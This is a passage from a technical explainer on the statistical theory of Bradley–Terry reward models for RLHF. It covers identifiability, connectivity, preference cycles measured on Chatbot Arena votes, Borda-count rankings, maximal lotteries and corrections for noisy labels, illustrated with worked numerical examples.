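Connectivity matters here too, but between features. If the two responses in every training pair are equally long, the data can't show how much length should count. If the longer response wins every comparison, the weight on length behaves like the score of an unbeaten response. The loss keeps falling as the weight grows, and only the limit on scores keeps it finite. Even accurate score gaps on the training pairs don't guarantee a good policy. Zhu and colleagues construct a four-response case in which choosing the response with the highest fitted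 score does badly on average, however many comparisons there are, while a policy that is cautious about rarely seen responses does well.

Some datasets contain more than one comparison per response. InstructGPT's labellers ranked several responses to each prompt, and OpenAI split every ranking into pairs. Zhu and colleagues prove that fitting these pairs also recovers the weights if the rankings follow the extension of Bradley–Terry to rankings, although fitting each ranking as a whole gives less variable estimates in large samples. Shared features are still necessary because the top response in a single ranking never loses a comparison.

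### When do real comparisons fit the Bradley–Terry model?

Everything so far has assumed that some set of true scores generates the choices. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, start instead from the data. A dataset consists of prompts, each with a chosen response and a rejected one. Let $P(x,a,b)$ be the probability that a record has prompt $x$, chosen response $a$ and rejected response $b$. The preference that the data encode for this pair is then

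$$\omega(a\succ b\mid x)=\frac{P(x,a,b)}{P(x,a,b)+P(x,b,a)}$$

This is the share of the pair's comparisons that $a$ wins. It exists for any data, whoever or whatever produced the labels.

Bradley–Terry scores can reproduce these shares exactly only if the odds multiply from one pair to the next. If A beats B at odds of 3 to 1 and B beats C at odds of 5 to 1, A must beat C at odds of 15 to 1, or about 94% of the time.

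Pukdee and colleagues prove that the odds always fit together if, for each prompt, the chosen and rejected responses come from independent draws. Suppose a developer builds synthetic comparisons from a good generator, which produces A, B and C with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and a bad generator, which produces them with probabilities 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. The chosen response always comes from the good generator. "A over B" then turns up with probability $0.6\times0.3=0.18$ and "B over A" with probability $0.3\times0.2=0.06$, which gives odds of 3 to 1. The other two pairs give 5 to 1 and 15 to 1, as required. The score is

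$$r(x,y)=\log\frac{p_+(y\mid x)}{p_-(y\mid x)}$$

where $p_+$ and $p_-$ are the probabilities under the good and bad generators. It comes to 1.10 for A, 0 for B and −1.61 for C. A response scores well if the good generator produces it much more often than the bad one does, which is useful only if the good generator deserves its name.

The converse is weaker. If the preferences fit Bradley–Terry, some independent pair of generators would produce the same preferences, but the actual data need not have come from such a pair. In ordinary data collection, a policy produces two responses and a labeller picks one. If the rejected response is excellent, the chosen one was probably even better, so the two are not independent even when the labeller follows the Bradley–Terry formula exactly. Pukdee and colleagues suggest treating strong dependence as a warning sign, for instance when someone produced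 the chosen response by editing the rejected one. But human comparisons would often show this dependence even when they fit Bradley–Terry. Checking the odds directly would be better, but it requires many labels on the same pairs, which few datasets have.

They also work out what training does whether or not the odds fit together. The expected Bradley–Terry loss equals

$$\text{constant}+Z\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\omega\;\big\|\;\sigma(r(x,a)-r(x,b))\big)\Big]$$

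The average weights each pair by how often it occurs in the data, $Z$ is a fixed positive number, and the KL divergence compares two coin tosses, one with the true probability and one with the predicted probability. If A beats B 73% of the time, the lowest possible expected loss on that pair is 0.58, because the choices are random. A model that predicts 88% has an expected loss of 0.66, and the extra 0.08 is the KL divergence, which is the only part of the loss that training can remove.

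With unlimited data, the fit is the KL projection of the true preferences onto the Bradley–Terry family, meaning the closest set of probabilities that the model can produce. If the model can reproduce the true preferences, the fit matches them on the pairs that the data contain, and the reward model is probability-consistent on those pairs. If it can't, the fit is a compromise that gives common pairs more weight and may get some rankings wrong.

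### Margin and connectivity

Pukdee and colleagues find that, with limited data, accuracy depends on the margin and the connectivity. The margin is the true gap in score between two responses. The model ranks a pair correctly as long as its error in estimating the gap is smaller than the gap itself. Connectivity describes how well the training comparisons constrain scores on the test responses. For any two reward models of the kind being trained, their average squared disagreement about gaps on the training pairs can be divided by the variance of the difference between their scores on the test responses. The connectivity $\lambda$ is the smallest value this ratio can take across all such pairs of models. When $\lambda$ is close to zero, two models can agree on nearly all the training data and still disagree about the test responses, so we can't tell from the data which is right.

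If the true scores belong to the class of models and all scores lie between $-B$ and $B$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the squared error in the gaps satisfies, up to a constant factor,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat\Delta-\Delta^*)^2\big]\;\lesssim\;\frac{1}{\lambda\,c_B}\left(\hat{\mathfrak R}+M_B\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta)}{n}}\right)$$

Here $\hat{\mathfrak R}$ measures how flexible the class of models is, and $c_B$ and $M_B$ depend only on the limit $B$. When every response has a separate score, $\lambda$ is proportional to a standard measure of how well connected the comparison graph is. When scores are linear, $\lambda$ depends on how well the training pairs cover the feature differences in the test pairs, which links the bound to Zhu and colleagues' bound.

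The mean squared error in the gaps can be used to bound ranking accuracy. Suppose this error is 0.04, and 90% of test pairs have a true gap of at least 1. By Markov's inequality, at most 4% of pairs can have an error of 1 or more. The model can misrank a pair with a true gap of at least 1 only if its error is that large, so it ranks at least 86% of all pairs correctly.

The researchers tested the theory on artificial data with 16 items, each of which served as both prompt and response. A small neural network generated the true scores, which lay between −1 and 1, and the researchers trained networks of the same design on the resulting comparisons. Accuracy rose substantially when they spaced the true scores evenly without changing their order. The gain was largest for the pairs whose original scores were closest, and it shrank as the amount of data grew.

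They then varied how the rejected responses were distributed. Connectivity was about 4 when nearly all items appeared about equally often as rejected responses, but fell to 0.03 when the rejected response almost always had a very low score and to 0.006 when it almost always had a very high one. Accuracy was poor whenever connectivity was low, but high connectivity didn't guarantee good accuracy. Choosing rejected responses to maximise connectivity helped when the gaps between scores were large, but made little difference when they were small, because even small errors were then enough to reverse the order.

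To test the KL projection, the researchers also altered the preferences so that no scores could reproduce them, while keeping the best-fitting scores the same. As the number of comparisons rose from 128 to 131,072, the learned scores moved closer to the best-fitting ones in both cases. Their typical error fell from 0.24 to 0.10 on the original data and from 0.25 to 0.07 on the altered data. The average error in the predicted probabilities fell from 6.9 to 2.8 percentage points on the original data, but only from 10.2 to 6.6 on the altered data. As the theory predicts, more comparisons of the same kind can't remove the error that remains on the altered data.

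Finally, they trained four linear reward models, each on 10,000 pairs from a different real dataset, using fixed features from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. They tested all four models on held-out pairs from UltraFeedback, a general instruction-following dataset, after relabelling those pairs with a stronger reward model.

| Training data | Average fitted gap | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
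|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

PKU-SafeRLHF and Anthropic's HH-RLHF both contain many comparisons about safety. They did worse than SHP, which draws on Reddit votes and had smaller gaps but higher connectivity to the test pairs. UltraFeedback did best, with large gaps and fairly high connectivity, but it had the advantage of being tested on its own kind of data.

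Four datasets are very few, and accuracy did not always rise with connectivity among them. PKU-SafeRLHF had about a quarter of HH-RLHF's connectivity but was slightly more accurate. UltraFeedback's connectivity to its own held-out pairs was only 0.0009, although by the researchers' definition it should be 1 when training and test pairs have the same distribution. The measure depends on the worst-covered of thousands of feature directions, so sampling error probably dominates it. The experiment does support the more modest claim that the subject matter of the comparisons can change accuracy by several percentage points.

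### Neural networks and order consistency

Sun and colleagues prove a convergence result for neural networks that turn a fixed list of $d$ numbers, summarising a prompt and response, into a score. Apart from logarithmic factors, the error in the predicted probabilities shrinks at least as fast as

$$n^{-\frac{(1+a)s}{(1+a)s+d}}$$

where $s$ measures how smoothly the true score varies with the features, and $a$ is larger when fewer comparisons are lopsided. The result assumes a sparse network with bounded weights and training that comes close to the best possible fit.

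With four features, $s=2$ and $a=1$, the exponent is −1/2, so four times as much data halves the bound. With the 4,096 features that an 8-billion-parameter Llama model produces, halving the bound takes about $2^{1025}$ times as much data. The theorem therefore shows that the method converges but doesn't explain why it works with tens of thousands of comparisons. A plausible explanation is that the true score depends on only a few combinations of the features, which the theorem doesn't assume.

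They also give a guarantee for the order of the scores alone, which requires only that labellers be more accurate when the gap between two responses is wider. In one version, if a model matches 99.75% of the labels, the percentage of pairs it ranks correctly is at least 75 minus the percentage of pairs on which labellers pick the better response less than about 97% of the time. Two labellers usually agree on only 60% to 80% of pairs, so no model could match 99.75% of ordinary labels. The argument is much simpler with unlimited data, because under Bradley–Terry the better response always wins more than half the time. A model that predicts each pair's more frequent winner therefore ranks the pair correctly.

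If only the order of the scores matters, the Bradley–Terry loss may not be the best way to recover it. Sun and colleagues instead trained a classifier to predict whether a response won its comparison from that response alone, and used the log-odds of a win as its score. They simulated labellers with an existing reward model, whose scores determined the chance of each choice, and judged each method by the quality of the response it scored highest out of 500. With 40,000 comparisons, Bradley–Terry did better when fewer than 10% of labels were wrong, but the classifier held up better as errors rose towards 38%. In a separate test with one level of noise, the classifier also did better at every dataset size from 5,000 to 40,000 comparisons.

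This result is surprising because the Bradley–Terry model often did worse even though the simulated labellers followed its formula exactly. Consistency only describes what happens with unlimited data. With a limited number of noisy labels, a method that uses the wrong formula can still pick better responses.

### The cost of a wide range of scores

When two scores are far apart, it is easy to tell which is higher but hard to measure the gap. If A wins 99% of the time, its score could be 4 or 6 points above B's, because the win rates predicted by those two gaps differ by less than two percentage points. If A and B are compared $n$ times and A wins each comparison with probability $p$, the standard error of the estimated gap is about $1/\sqrt{np(1-p)}$. Reducing it to half a point takes 16 comparisons if the true gap is 0, 38 if it is 2, about 600 if it is 5, and about 88,000 if it is 10. Beyond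 the first few points, each additional point multiplies the number of comparisons needed by nearly $e$, or 2.7.

The reason is that the logistic curve flattens out. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, explain that the error in a score is roughly the error in the predicted probability divided by the curve's slope, which shrinks exponentially as the gap between scores grows. The same slope accounts for $\gamma$ in Zhu and colleagues' bound and $c_B$ in Pukdee and colleagues' bound. This matters in practice because a question with a single correct answer can easily produce gaps this wide.

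Choosing comparisons carefully can greatly reduce the number needed. Suppose A's score is 10 points above F's and four other responses lie between them, 2 points apart. Measuring the five small gaps and adding them up takes about 950 comparisons, instead of the 88,000 needed to compare A with F directly to the same accuracy. Chen and colleagues use a related idea when labellers compare new responses during training. If the opponent always comes from a weak starting policy, almost any new response wins, so the labels give little information about how to improve further. Their method draws opponents from a recent version of the policy, which it updates at intervals. The number of comparisons needed for a good policy then grows only polynomially with the range of scores, although earlier researchers had suspected that exponential growth was unavoidable. This guarantee applies to the policy and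 does not ensure that every score is accurate.

Close comparisons also have a drawback, because labellers get more of them wrong. In an example from Sun and colleagues, labellers choose the better of two random responses 67% of the time when the scores have a variance of 1 and 84% of the time when the variance is 10. This is one reason Sun and colleagues recommend comparing responses to different prompts, which tend to differ more in quality. In their simulations this improved the reward models, especially when the responses to each prompt were similar. The choice between wide and narrow gaps therefore depends on whether the model needs the order of the scores or the distances between them.

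Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, question whether the distances between scores mean anything if labellers only compare responses. They prefer to measure how often a reward model misorders two typical responses, which is enough for selecting among samples. Their doubt is too strong if the Bradley–Terry formula is correct, because the frequencies of choices then determine the distances. But those distances depend on the formula. Under Bradley–Terry, a gap that produces wins 99.995% of the time is ten times as wide as one that produces wins 73% of the time. Under Thurstone's model with Gaussian noise, it is only about 6.4 times as wide. The order of the scores is the same under both. When each response appears in one comparison, the data can hardly show which formula is right, so the evidence for the distances between scores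 is much weaker than the evidence for their order.

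## What does the model learn when no single score explains the choices?

Under the Bradley–Terry model, odds must multiply from one pair to the next, so log-odds must add. Anyone with enough votes can test this by taking a loop of comparisons, such as A against B, B against C, and C against A, and adding up the log-odds that the first response in each pair wins. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, proves that scores matching every win rate exist if and only if this sum is zero around every loop. The proof assumes that a chain of comparisons links every response to every other, and that no win rate is 0% or 100%.

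If each log-odds is a difference between two scores, the sum around the loop is $(r_A-r_B)+(r_B-r_C)+(r_C-r_A)$, which is zero. Conversely, if every loop sums to zero, we can construct scores by giving one response a score of zero and scoring each of the others by adding up the log-odds along a path of comparisons that leads to it. The choice of path doesn't matter, because two paths with different totals would together form a loop whose sum isn't zero.

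Rock-paper-scissors preferences fail the test badly. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 60% of the time, each log-odds is 0.41 and the three sum to 1.22. When the three pairs are equally common, the best fit gives all three responses the same score and predicts 50% for each pair. Any scores without ties would get at least one of the three majorities wrong.

Majority preferences can form a cycle even when each person's ranking is consistent. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of three people ranking colours. Ana's order is red, blue, green. Bob's is green, red, blue, and Carla's is blue, green, red. Two of the three prefer red to blue, two prefer blue to green, and two prefer green to red. Social choice theorists call this a Condorcet cycle.

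Choices can also fail the test without such a cycle. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, again each 60% of the time. The majorities agree on the order A, B, C, but the log-odds around the loop sum to 0.41 instead of zero. Under Bradley–Terry, A would have to beat C 69% of the time. If all three pairs are equally common, the fitted scores are about 0.27, 0 and −0.27. These scores give the right order but predict win rates of 57%, 57% and 63% instead of 60% for each pair.

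### A response that wins every contest and still comes second

The model can also get the order wrong, even when the majority prefers the better option in every pair. In an example from Xing, the true scores of A, B and C are 2, 1 and 0, but labellers notice some differences more easily than others. The three pairs are equally common, and the log-odds are 1 unit for A over B, 1 for A over C and 5 for B over C, where a unit is some small number.

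By Zermelo's equation, predicted and actual wins balance for each response at the best fit. A win rate near 50% is roughly a half plus a quarter of the log-odds, so for small log-odds the same balance holds for the log-odds themselves. Each response's score gaps to the other two must add up to its observed log-odds against them. With C's score set to zero, and $a$ and $b$ as the scores of A and B, this gives

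$$(a-b)+a=1+1=2,\qquad (b-a)+b=-1+5=4$$

The solution is $a=8/3$ and $b=10/3$. The model ranks B above A, although A beats both B and C. Raising B's score brings the prediction for B against C closer to the truth, and this improvement outweighs the extra error on A against B.

Xing reports that the reversal still occurs when the unit is as large as 0.4. Solving the exact equations at that size gives scores of 0.98 for A, 1.11 for B and 0 for C.

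| Comparison | True win rate | Predicted win rate |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 60% | 47% |
| A over C | 60% | 73% |
| B over C | 88% | 75% |

These scores are the KL projection of the true preferences, so the model is not order-consistent. It is also not policy-consistent when the policy can choose any response, because the policy would then choose B.

### The model ranks by average win rate

In this example, A wins 60% of its comparisons on average and B wins 64%. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that Bradley–Terry training ranks responses by this average, called the Borda count, when every pair is equally common. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives a short derivation that also covers other sampling schemes, as long as the two responses in each pair are drawn independently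 from the same distribution.

Let $D(z)$ be the chance of drawing response $z$, and $P(y\succ z)$ the true chance that a labeller prefers $y$ to $z$. The derivative of the expected loss with respect to the score of $y$ is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial r(y)}=D(y)\sum_z D(z)\Big[\sigma\big(r(y)-r(z)\big)-P(y\succ z)\Big]$$

At the best fit this is zero for every response, so

$$\text{Borda}(y)=\sum_z D(z)\,P(y\succ z)=\sum_z D(z)\,\sigma\big(r(y)-r(z)\big)$$

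The right-hand side depends on $y$ only through its score and increases with that score, so a response with a higher Borda count must have a higher score. The equation is the same as Zermelo's. He assumed that choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula, but the argument here holds without that assumption.

Siththaranjan and colleagues checked the result on a toy problem whose options were numbers from 0 to 1. An option below 0.8 was worth its own number. An option above 0.8 was worth either twice its number or nothing, with equal probability. An option's average worth therefore equals its number, but the option 0.9 is worth nothing half the time and then loses to nearly every other option. Its Borda count is only about 0.5, compared with 0.8 for the option 0.7. The learned scores closely followed the Borda count.

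The theorem assumes unlimited data, a finite best fit and a separate, unrestricted score for every response. Siththaranjan and colleagues guarantee the finite fit by adding a small penalty on large scores. Real reward models compute scores from shared features, and then the scores may not even follow the Borda order. Halpern and colleagues describe cases, for scores that are linear in fixed features, in which every labeller prefers one response to another but the fitted model ranks them the other way round. This can happen because one set of weights has to fit all the comparisons at once, and misranking the unanimous pair can lower the overall loss.

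### The order depends on the opponents

A response's average win rate depends on which responses it was compared with. If choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula, this doesn't affect the order, because a response with a higher true score is more likely to beat any given opponent. Otherwise, the choice of opponents can determine which response ranks higher.

In the earlier example, A beats B and C 60% of the time each, and B beats C 88% of the time. Against an opponent drawn from A and B, A's win rate is about 10 percentage points higher than B's, counting a response as winning half the time against its own copy. Against C, B's win rate is 28 points higher than A's. B therefore has the higher Borda count if C makes up more than about 26% of the responses, and A has it if C is rarer. If C is a poor response that an early policy often produces, a reward model trained on that policy's responses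 ranks B first. If a later policy rarely produces C, a model trained on fresh comparisons ranks A first, even though the labellers' preferences have not changed.

Maura-Rivero and colleagues show the same effect with five people, three of whom prefer blue to red and two of whom prefer red to blue. A model trained on that pair alone ranks blue first. The example then adds green, which the first three people like least and the other two place between red and blue. If each person compares every pair once, red wins 7 comparisons, blue wins 6 and green wins 2, so the model ranks red first. Its scores predict that red beats blue 58% of the time, but the true rate is 40%. Average win rates may or may not be a fair way to combine different tastes, but adding an option that is nobody's favorite probably shouldn't change which one the model ranks first.

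Language models make this problem worse because they often produce many versions of one answer. Twenty paraphrases of C count as twenty opponents. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy from Ariel Procaccia and colleagues, which gives a response less weight in the loss when many others are similar to it. Adding near-copies then has little effect on the scores, provided that small changes to a response change its win rates only slightly. This guarantee depends on how well the chosen measure captures similarity between responses.

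### When does the fit still find the best order?

One reasonable standard is that an order should contradict as few choices as possible. Duchi, Mackey and Jordan (2010), in *On the Consistency of Ranking Algorithms*, point out that finding such an order is NP-hard, which is widely thought to mean that no efficient method can do it in every case. Bradley–Terry training minimises a convex loss, which computers can usually do efficiently, so it very probably can't always find such an order.

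Cycles make the general problem hard, so Duchi and colleagues also studied a low-noise setting without them. A's lead over B is the share of all comparisons in which A beats B, minus the share in which B beats A. The low-noise condition requires that if A leads B and B leads C, A's lead over C is at least the sum of the other two leads. They prove that even under this condition, any method that adds up a convex penalty on each score difference, including the Bradley–Terry loss, can fail to find the best order.

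In an example from one of their proofs, every 100 comparisons include 25 between A and B, which A always wins, one between B and C, which B wins, and 74 between A and C, of which A wins 50 and loses 24. The leads are 25, 1 and 26, so the low-noise condition holds, and the best order is A, B, C. The Bradley–Terry fit gives A a score of 0.79, C a score of 0 and B a score of −2.47, which puts C far above B even though B wins every comparison between them. This happens because B loses 25 of its 26 comparisons, and its single win over C carries little weight in the training loss.

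Duchi and colleagues prove that a different loss always succeeds under the low-noise condition. This loss is linear in the score differences, with a penalty that keeps the scores from growing without limit. It ranks responses by wins minus losses, which in the example gives the right order, with +51 for A, −24 for B and −27 for C. They also tested the linear loss on 100,000 film ratings, weighting each pair by the difference between its two ratings. With 160,000 training pairs, its average error was 0.461, against 0.474 for the logistic loss. The linear loss had the lowest error in all but one run, though the margin was small.

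The example fails because some pairs occur more often than others. If every pair were equally common, wins minus losses would give the same order as the Borda count, so Bradley–Terry training would also give the correct order under the low-noise condition. *A Statistical Convergence Perspective of Algorithms for Rank Aggregation from Pairwise Data* (2014), by Arun Rajkumar and Shivani Agarwal, gives a weaker condition that is enough when all pairs count equally. It requires that A have a higher average win rate than B whenever a majority prefers A to B. The Borda theorem shows why this is sufficient. Choices that follow the Bradley–Terry formula always meet the condition, and so do many that don't follow it, such as the transitive case with three 60% win rates. Xing's reversal example violates the condition because A beats B but has the lower average win rate.

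The low-noise condition of Duchi and colleagues is so strict that Bradley–Terry choices can violate it. With scores of 2, 1 and 0 and equally common pairs, the top response beats the middle one by 46 percentage points, and the middle one beats the bottom one by 46. The condition requires the top response to beat the bottom one by at least the sum, 92 points, but it does so by only 76. Bradley–Terry training still recovers the correct order, so a dataset can fail the condition and still produce the right ranking.

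*Statistical Consistency of Ranking Methods in A Rank-Differentiable Probability Space* argues that the negative result may not be conclusive, because it depends on assumptions about the data, and notes that pairwise methods work very well in practice. Duchi, Mackey and Jordan later proposed combining many partial preferences before fitting any scores. Their method suits web search, where thousands of people issue the same query, better than reward modelling, where a response usually appears in one comparison.

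Whether the Borda theorem applies to a reward model depends on how developers form the pairs. It applies if both responses come independently from the same policy. If developers instead pair a strong model's answers with a weak one's, or an original answer with its edited version, some pairings of response types are common and others never occur, so the order can also differ from the Borda count.

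### How far do real votes depart from a single score?

Xing ran the cycle test on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two chatbots, and treated each chatbot as a single item to be scored. The data contained 57,477 contests among 64 chatbots. Xing dropped ties, which made up 31% of the contests, and kept only the pairs of chatbots with at least 100 decisive votes. This left 32 chatbots, 74 pairs and 15,001 votes.

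The log-odds of these pairs can be split into a part that fits a single score per item and a cyclic part that no such scores can represent. The cyclic part accounted for 4.2% of the total squared log-odds, with more weight on pairs that had more votes. Chance variation in the votes would produce some cycles even if scores explained everything, so Xing simulated 2,000 sets of votes from the best-fitting Bradley–Terry model. The cyclic share averaged 2.5% in these simulations and was as high as in the real data in about 0.8% of them (p = 0.008).

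The result remained significant with a minimum of 50 votes per pair (p = 0.046) and with a minimum of 200 (p = 0.008). Counting each tie as half a win for each side weakened it to p = 0.06. The excess was largest for coding prompts, at 8.1% against an expected 4.5%, and absent for mathematics, but neither subject had enough votes for a firm conclusion.

So the departure from a single score is probably real but small. The best scores lose 0.0034 bits per comparison relative to the observed win rates, and Xing estimates that about 0.0013 bits remain after allowing for noise. For an evenly matched pair, that remainder corresponds to an error of about 2 percentage points in the predicted win rate. In the rock-paper-scissors case with 60% win rates, the loss is 0.029 bits, over twenty times as large.

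The study is weaker evidence about responses to a single prompt, which are what a reward model scores. Averaging over prompts can create a cycle among chatbots even when the answers to each prompt contain none, for example if one chatbot beats another mainly on coding questions and loses to a third mainly on poems. Averaging can also hide cycles that run in different directions on different prompts. A small average error matters little when two responses have very different scores, but it can reverse their order when the scores are close, and a policy late in training may produce mostly responses with close scores.

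### Models that keep the cycles

A general preference model avoids the problem by taking two responses as input and predicting the probability that a labeller prefers the first. *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) notes that such a model reduces to Bradley–Terry if its output for a pair is computed from the difference between two scores. Without that restriction, it can represent cyclic preferences.

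*Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) describes a model that gives each pair of responses a joint score, whose sign reverses when the responses are swapped. This permits cycles. For example, rock, scissors and paper can be placed in that order at equal distances round a circle, with the joint score equal to the sine of the angle from one to the other. The sine is positive for each step round the circle, so rock beats scissors, scissors beats paper, and paper beats rock. A Bradley–Terry model can't represent this cycle because it gives each item a single score, and if rock scores higher than scissors and scissors higher than paper, rock must also score higher than paper.

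Such a model gives probabilities for pairs, but a policy still has to choose responses. If one response beats every other by majority, called a Condorcet winner, the choice is easy. In Xing's example it is A, and among the five people it is blue. In a cycle there is no such response, and the usual solution is to choose at random with carefully set probabilities. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) sets this out as a game between two policies. Let $P(\pi\succ\pi')$ be the chance that a labeller prefers a response from $\pi$ to one from $\pi'$. The solution is

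$$\pi^*=\arg\max_{\pi}\min_{\pi'}P(\pi\succ\pi')$$

No other policy beats $\pi^*$ more than half the time. Machine learning researchers call such a policy a von Neumann winner, and social choice theorists call it a maximal lottery. If preferences among three responses form an evenly balanced rock-paper-scissors cycle, $\pi^*$ chooses each response a third of the time. Nash learning from human feedback, a method from Rémi Munos and colleagues, trains a language model towards this solution by having it compete against versions of itself.

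When a cycle is uneven, the von Neumann winner can favor an answer that doesn't have the highest average win rate. Suppose A beats B 90% of the time, B beats C 60% of the time and C beats A 60% of the time. A has the highest average win rate, at 65%, compared with 50% for C and 35% for B. But the von Neumann winner chooses C two-thirds of the time, and A and B one-sixth of the time each, because a policy that often chose A would lose to C. This makes sense in a contest against a rival policy, but it is less obviously right for a chatbot whose users see only one answer.

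Keeping the whole pattern of preferences also takes more computation. *Inference-Time Nash Alignment* (2026) replaces best-of-N with a method that draws N responses, compares every pair and solves a linear program to find the probabilities for choosing among them. For 64 responses, best-of-N needs 64 scores, while this method needs preference probabilities for 2,016 pairs. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that the policy also has to be random when no response has a majority over all the others, so two users who ask the same question may get quite different answers. Paraphrases are still a problem too. Halpern and colleagues report that exact copies of a response don't disturb a maximal lottery, but near-copies can, however close they are.

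There is some evidence that Nash learning produces better policies. Zeng and colleagues report that on text summarisation, a model trained this way had a win rate of 59.8% against the same model trained with a reward model. This is only one task, and the two methods also differ in how they train the policy, so the result doesn't show that cycles were responsible.

A general preference model learns from the same labels as a reward model. Xing notes that it may reproduce the observed choices, including cycles, without showing which response is really better. Reproducing a cycle is no improvement if the cycle exists because labellers overlooked something. When each pair has only one vote, the data contain little direct evidence of cycles, so the extra flexibility may mostly fit noise. On the Arena votes, even a perfect general model would predict choices only about 0.0013 bits per comparison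 better than the best scores.

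## Which labelling mistakes leave the learned ranking intact?

Suppose one response really is better and the only trouble is that some labels are wrong, because people misread the question, rush or click the wrong button. In the simplest model of such mistakes, every label has the same probability $e$ of coming out as the opposite of what the labeller would otherwise have chosen. If A beats B with probability $p$ without these flips, the dataset shows A winning with probability

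$$p'=(1-e)\,p+e\,(1-p)=e+(1-2e)\,p$$

Flipping 20% of the labels shrinks a 73% majority to 64% and an 88% majority to 73%. A flip rate of $e$ multiplies a majority's distance from 50% by $1-2e$, so the majority stays on the same side as long as $e$ is below one half.

Flips break the Bradley–Terry formula. If three responses have true scores of 2, 1 and 0, the gaps are 1, 1 and 2. After 20% flips, the log-odds in the data are 0.57, 0.57 and 0.99. The formula requires the first two to add up to the third, but they add up to 1.14, so no set of scores fits all three. Wide gaps shrink the most, because even the best response can't win more than 80% of its recorded comparisons, which limits its log-odds to 1.39. Xing points out that if labellers are instead equally inattentive to every difference, all the log-odds shrink by the same factor, and scores can still fit them exactly.

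Flipping each label with the same probability $e < 1/2$ doesn't change the learned ranking if both responses in each pair are drawn independently from the same distribution. Halpern and colleagues show that Bradley–Terry training then ranks responses by Borda count. Flips change a Borda count of $b$ to $e+(1-2e)b$, which increases with $b$, so the order stays the same.

With other ways of forming pairs, even uniform flips can reverse the order. Suppose A, B, D and C have true scores of 4, 3, 1.5 and 0, and labellers compare only A with C, B with D, and D with C. Without flips, the model recovers every score. With 20% flips, A's log-odds over C fall from 4 to 1.32, while the two smaller gaps fall from 1.5 to 0.80 each. The three comparisons form no loop, so the model fits them all exactly. With C at 0, it scores A at 1.32 and B at 1.61. More labels for these three pairs won't correct the order.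 Direct comparisons of A with B would correct it if they made up more than about 4% of the data, assuming the other three pairs are equally common.

### When some comparisons attract more mistakes

Labelling mistakes are unlikely to be uniform in practice, since some responses take longer to read or check than others. Take scores of 2, 1 and 0 for A, B and C again, with all pairs equally common. Suppose A is so long that labellers skim any pair containing it, and 40% of those labels flip, while no labels on B against C flip. A still wins most of its comparisons with B (55%) and with C (58%), but its average win rate is now 56% and B's is 59%, so the model ranks B first.

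If 40% of the labels on each of the three pairs had flipped, A would have stayed on top. Correcting every label on B against C, and no others, would then turn a correct ranking into an incorrect one. Removing errors reliably helps the ranking only if they are removed evenly across comparisons.

Flips in one direction can do more damage than flips spread evenly across the labels, because they can overturn a majority. Suppose careful labellers would choose A over B 60% of the time, but B comes from a famous model, so 40% of the choices for A become choices for B. A's share falls to $0.6\times0.6=36\%$, although only 24% of the labels on this pair have flipped. If every label had been equally likely to flip, the same number of flips would have left A with about 55%, still a majority.

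A habit of choosing whichever response appears first is less harmful. If the display order is random, the habit favours A as often as B, so it acts like uniform flips. Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025) prove a similar result in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* for errors that depend on a response's position in the pair. They also apply it to labellers who favour GPT-4's answers over GPT-3's regardless of quality. The result does not cover that case, because the preference depends on which model wrote the response, not on its position, and the 36% example shows the harm such a preference can do.

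Mistakes can also depend on who labels a pair. If developers assign pairs to labellers at random, only the average flip rate matters for the ranking. Eight labellers who flip 10% of their labels and two who click at random flip 18% of labels overall, spread evenly over the pairs. But if the two random clickers label every pair containing A, the result is like the example with the long answer.

### Correcting for a known flip rate

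If the flip rate is known, a change to the loss can cancel the flips on average. Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues (2013), in *Learning with Noisy Labels*, introduced the method for classification in general. Let $z$ be the score of the recorded winner minus the score of the recorded loser, and $\ell(z)$ the ordinary loss. With uniform flips, the corrected loss is

$$\tilde\ell(z)=\frac{(1-e)\,\ell(z)-e\,\ell(-z)}{1-2e}$$

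To see why it works, take a comparison whose gap would be $z$ without a flip. The flip changes it to $-z$ with probability $e$, so the expected corrected loss is

$$(1-e)\,\tilde\ell(z)+e\,\tilde\ell(-z)=\frac{\big[(1-e)^2-e^2\big]\,\ell(z)}{1-2e}=\ell(z)$$

The terms in $\ell(-z)$ cancel, and $(1-e)^2-e^2$ equals $1-2e$, so training on flipped labels with the corrected loss is, on average, the same as training on clean labels with the ordinary loss. With unlimited data, this recovers the original probabilities as well as the order.

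The correction makes the estimates noisier. The main term in Natarajan and colleagues' error bound is proportional to $1/(1-2e)$, so with 40% of labels flipped it is five times as large as with clean labels, and bringing it back to the clean-label value takes 25 times as many comparisons.

For the Bradley–Terry loss there is a further problem. Since $\ell(-z)=\ell(z)+z$, the corrected loss simplifies to

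$$\tilde\ell(z)=\ell(z)-\frac{e}{1-2e}\,z$$

With 20% of labels flipped, this loss equals the ordinary loss minus a third of the score gap, so it keeps falling as the gap grows. If a pair has many labels, those that point the other way limit the gap. But most pairs have only one label, and a flexible network can then lower the loss without limit by widening every gap in the recorded direction, even when the label is wrong. Preventing this requires capping the scores or stopping training early.

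Estimating the flip rate is a separate problem. Natarajan and colleagues tune it on held-out data. A developer could also mix in comparisons with obvious answers and count the labellers' mistakes. Overestimating the rate can produce impossible win rates. If A wins 85% of its recorded comparisons with B and the assumed flip rate is 20%, the formula puts A's true win rate at 108%, and the fitted gap between A and B is infinite.

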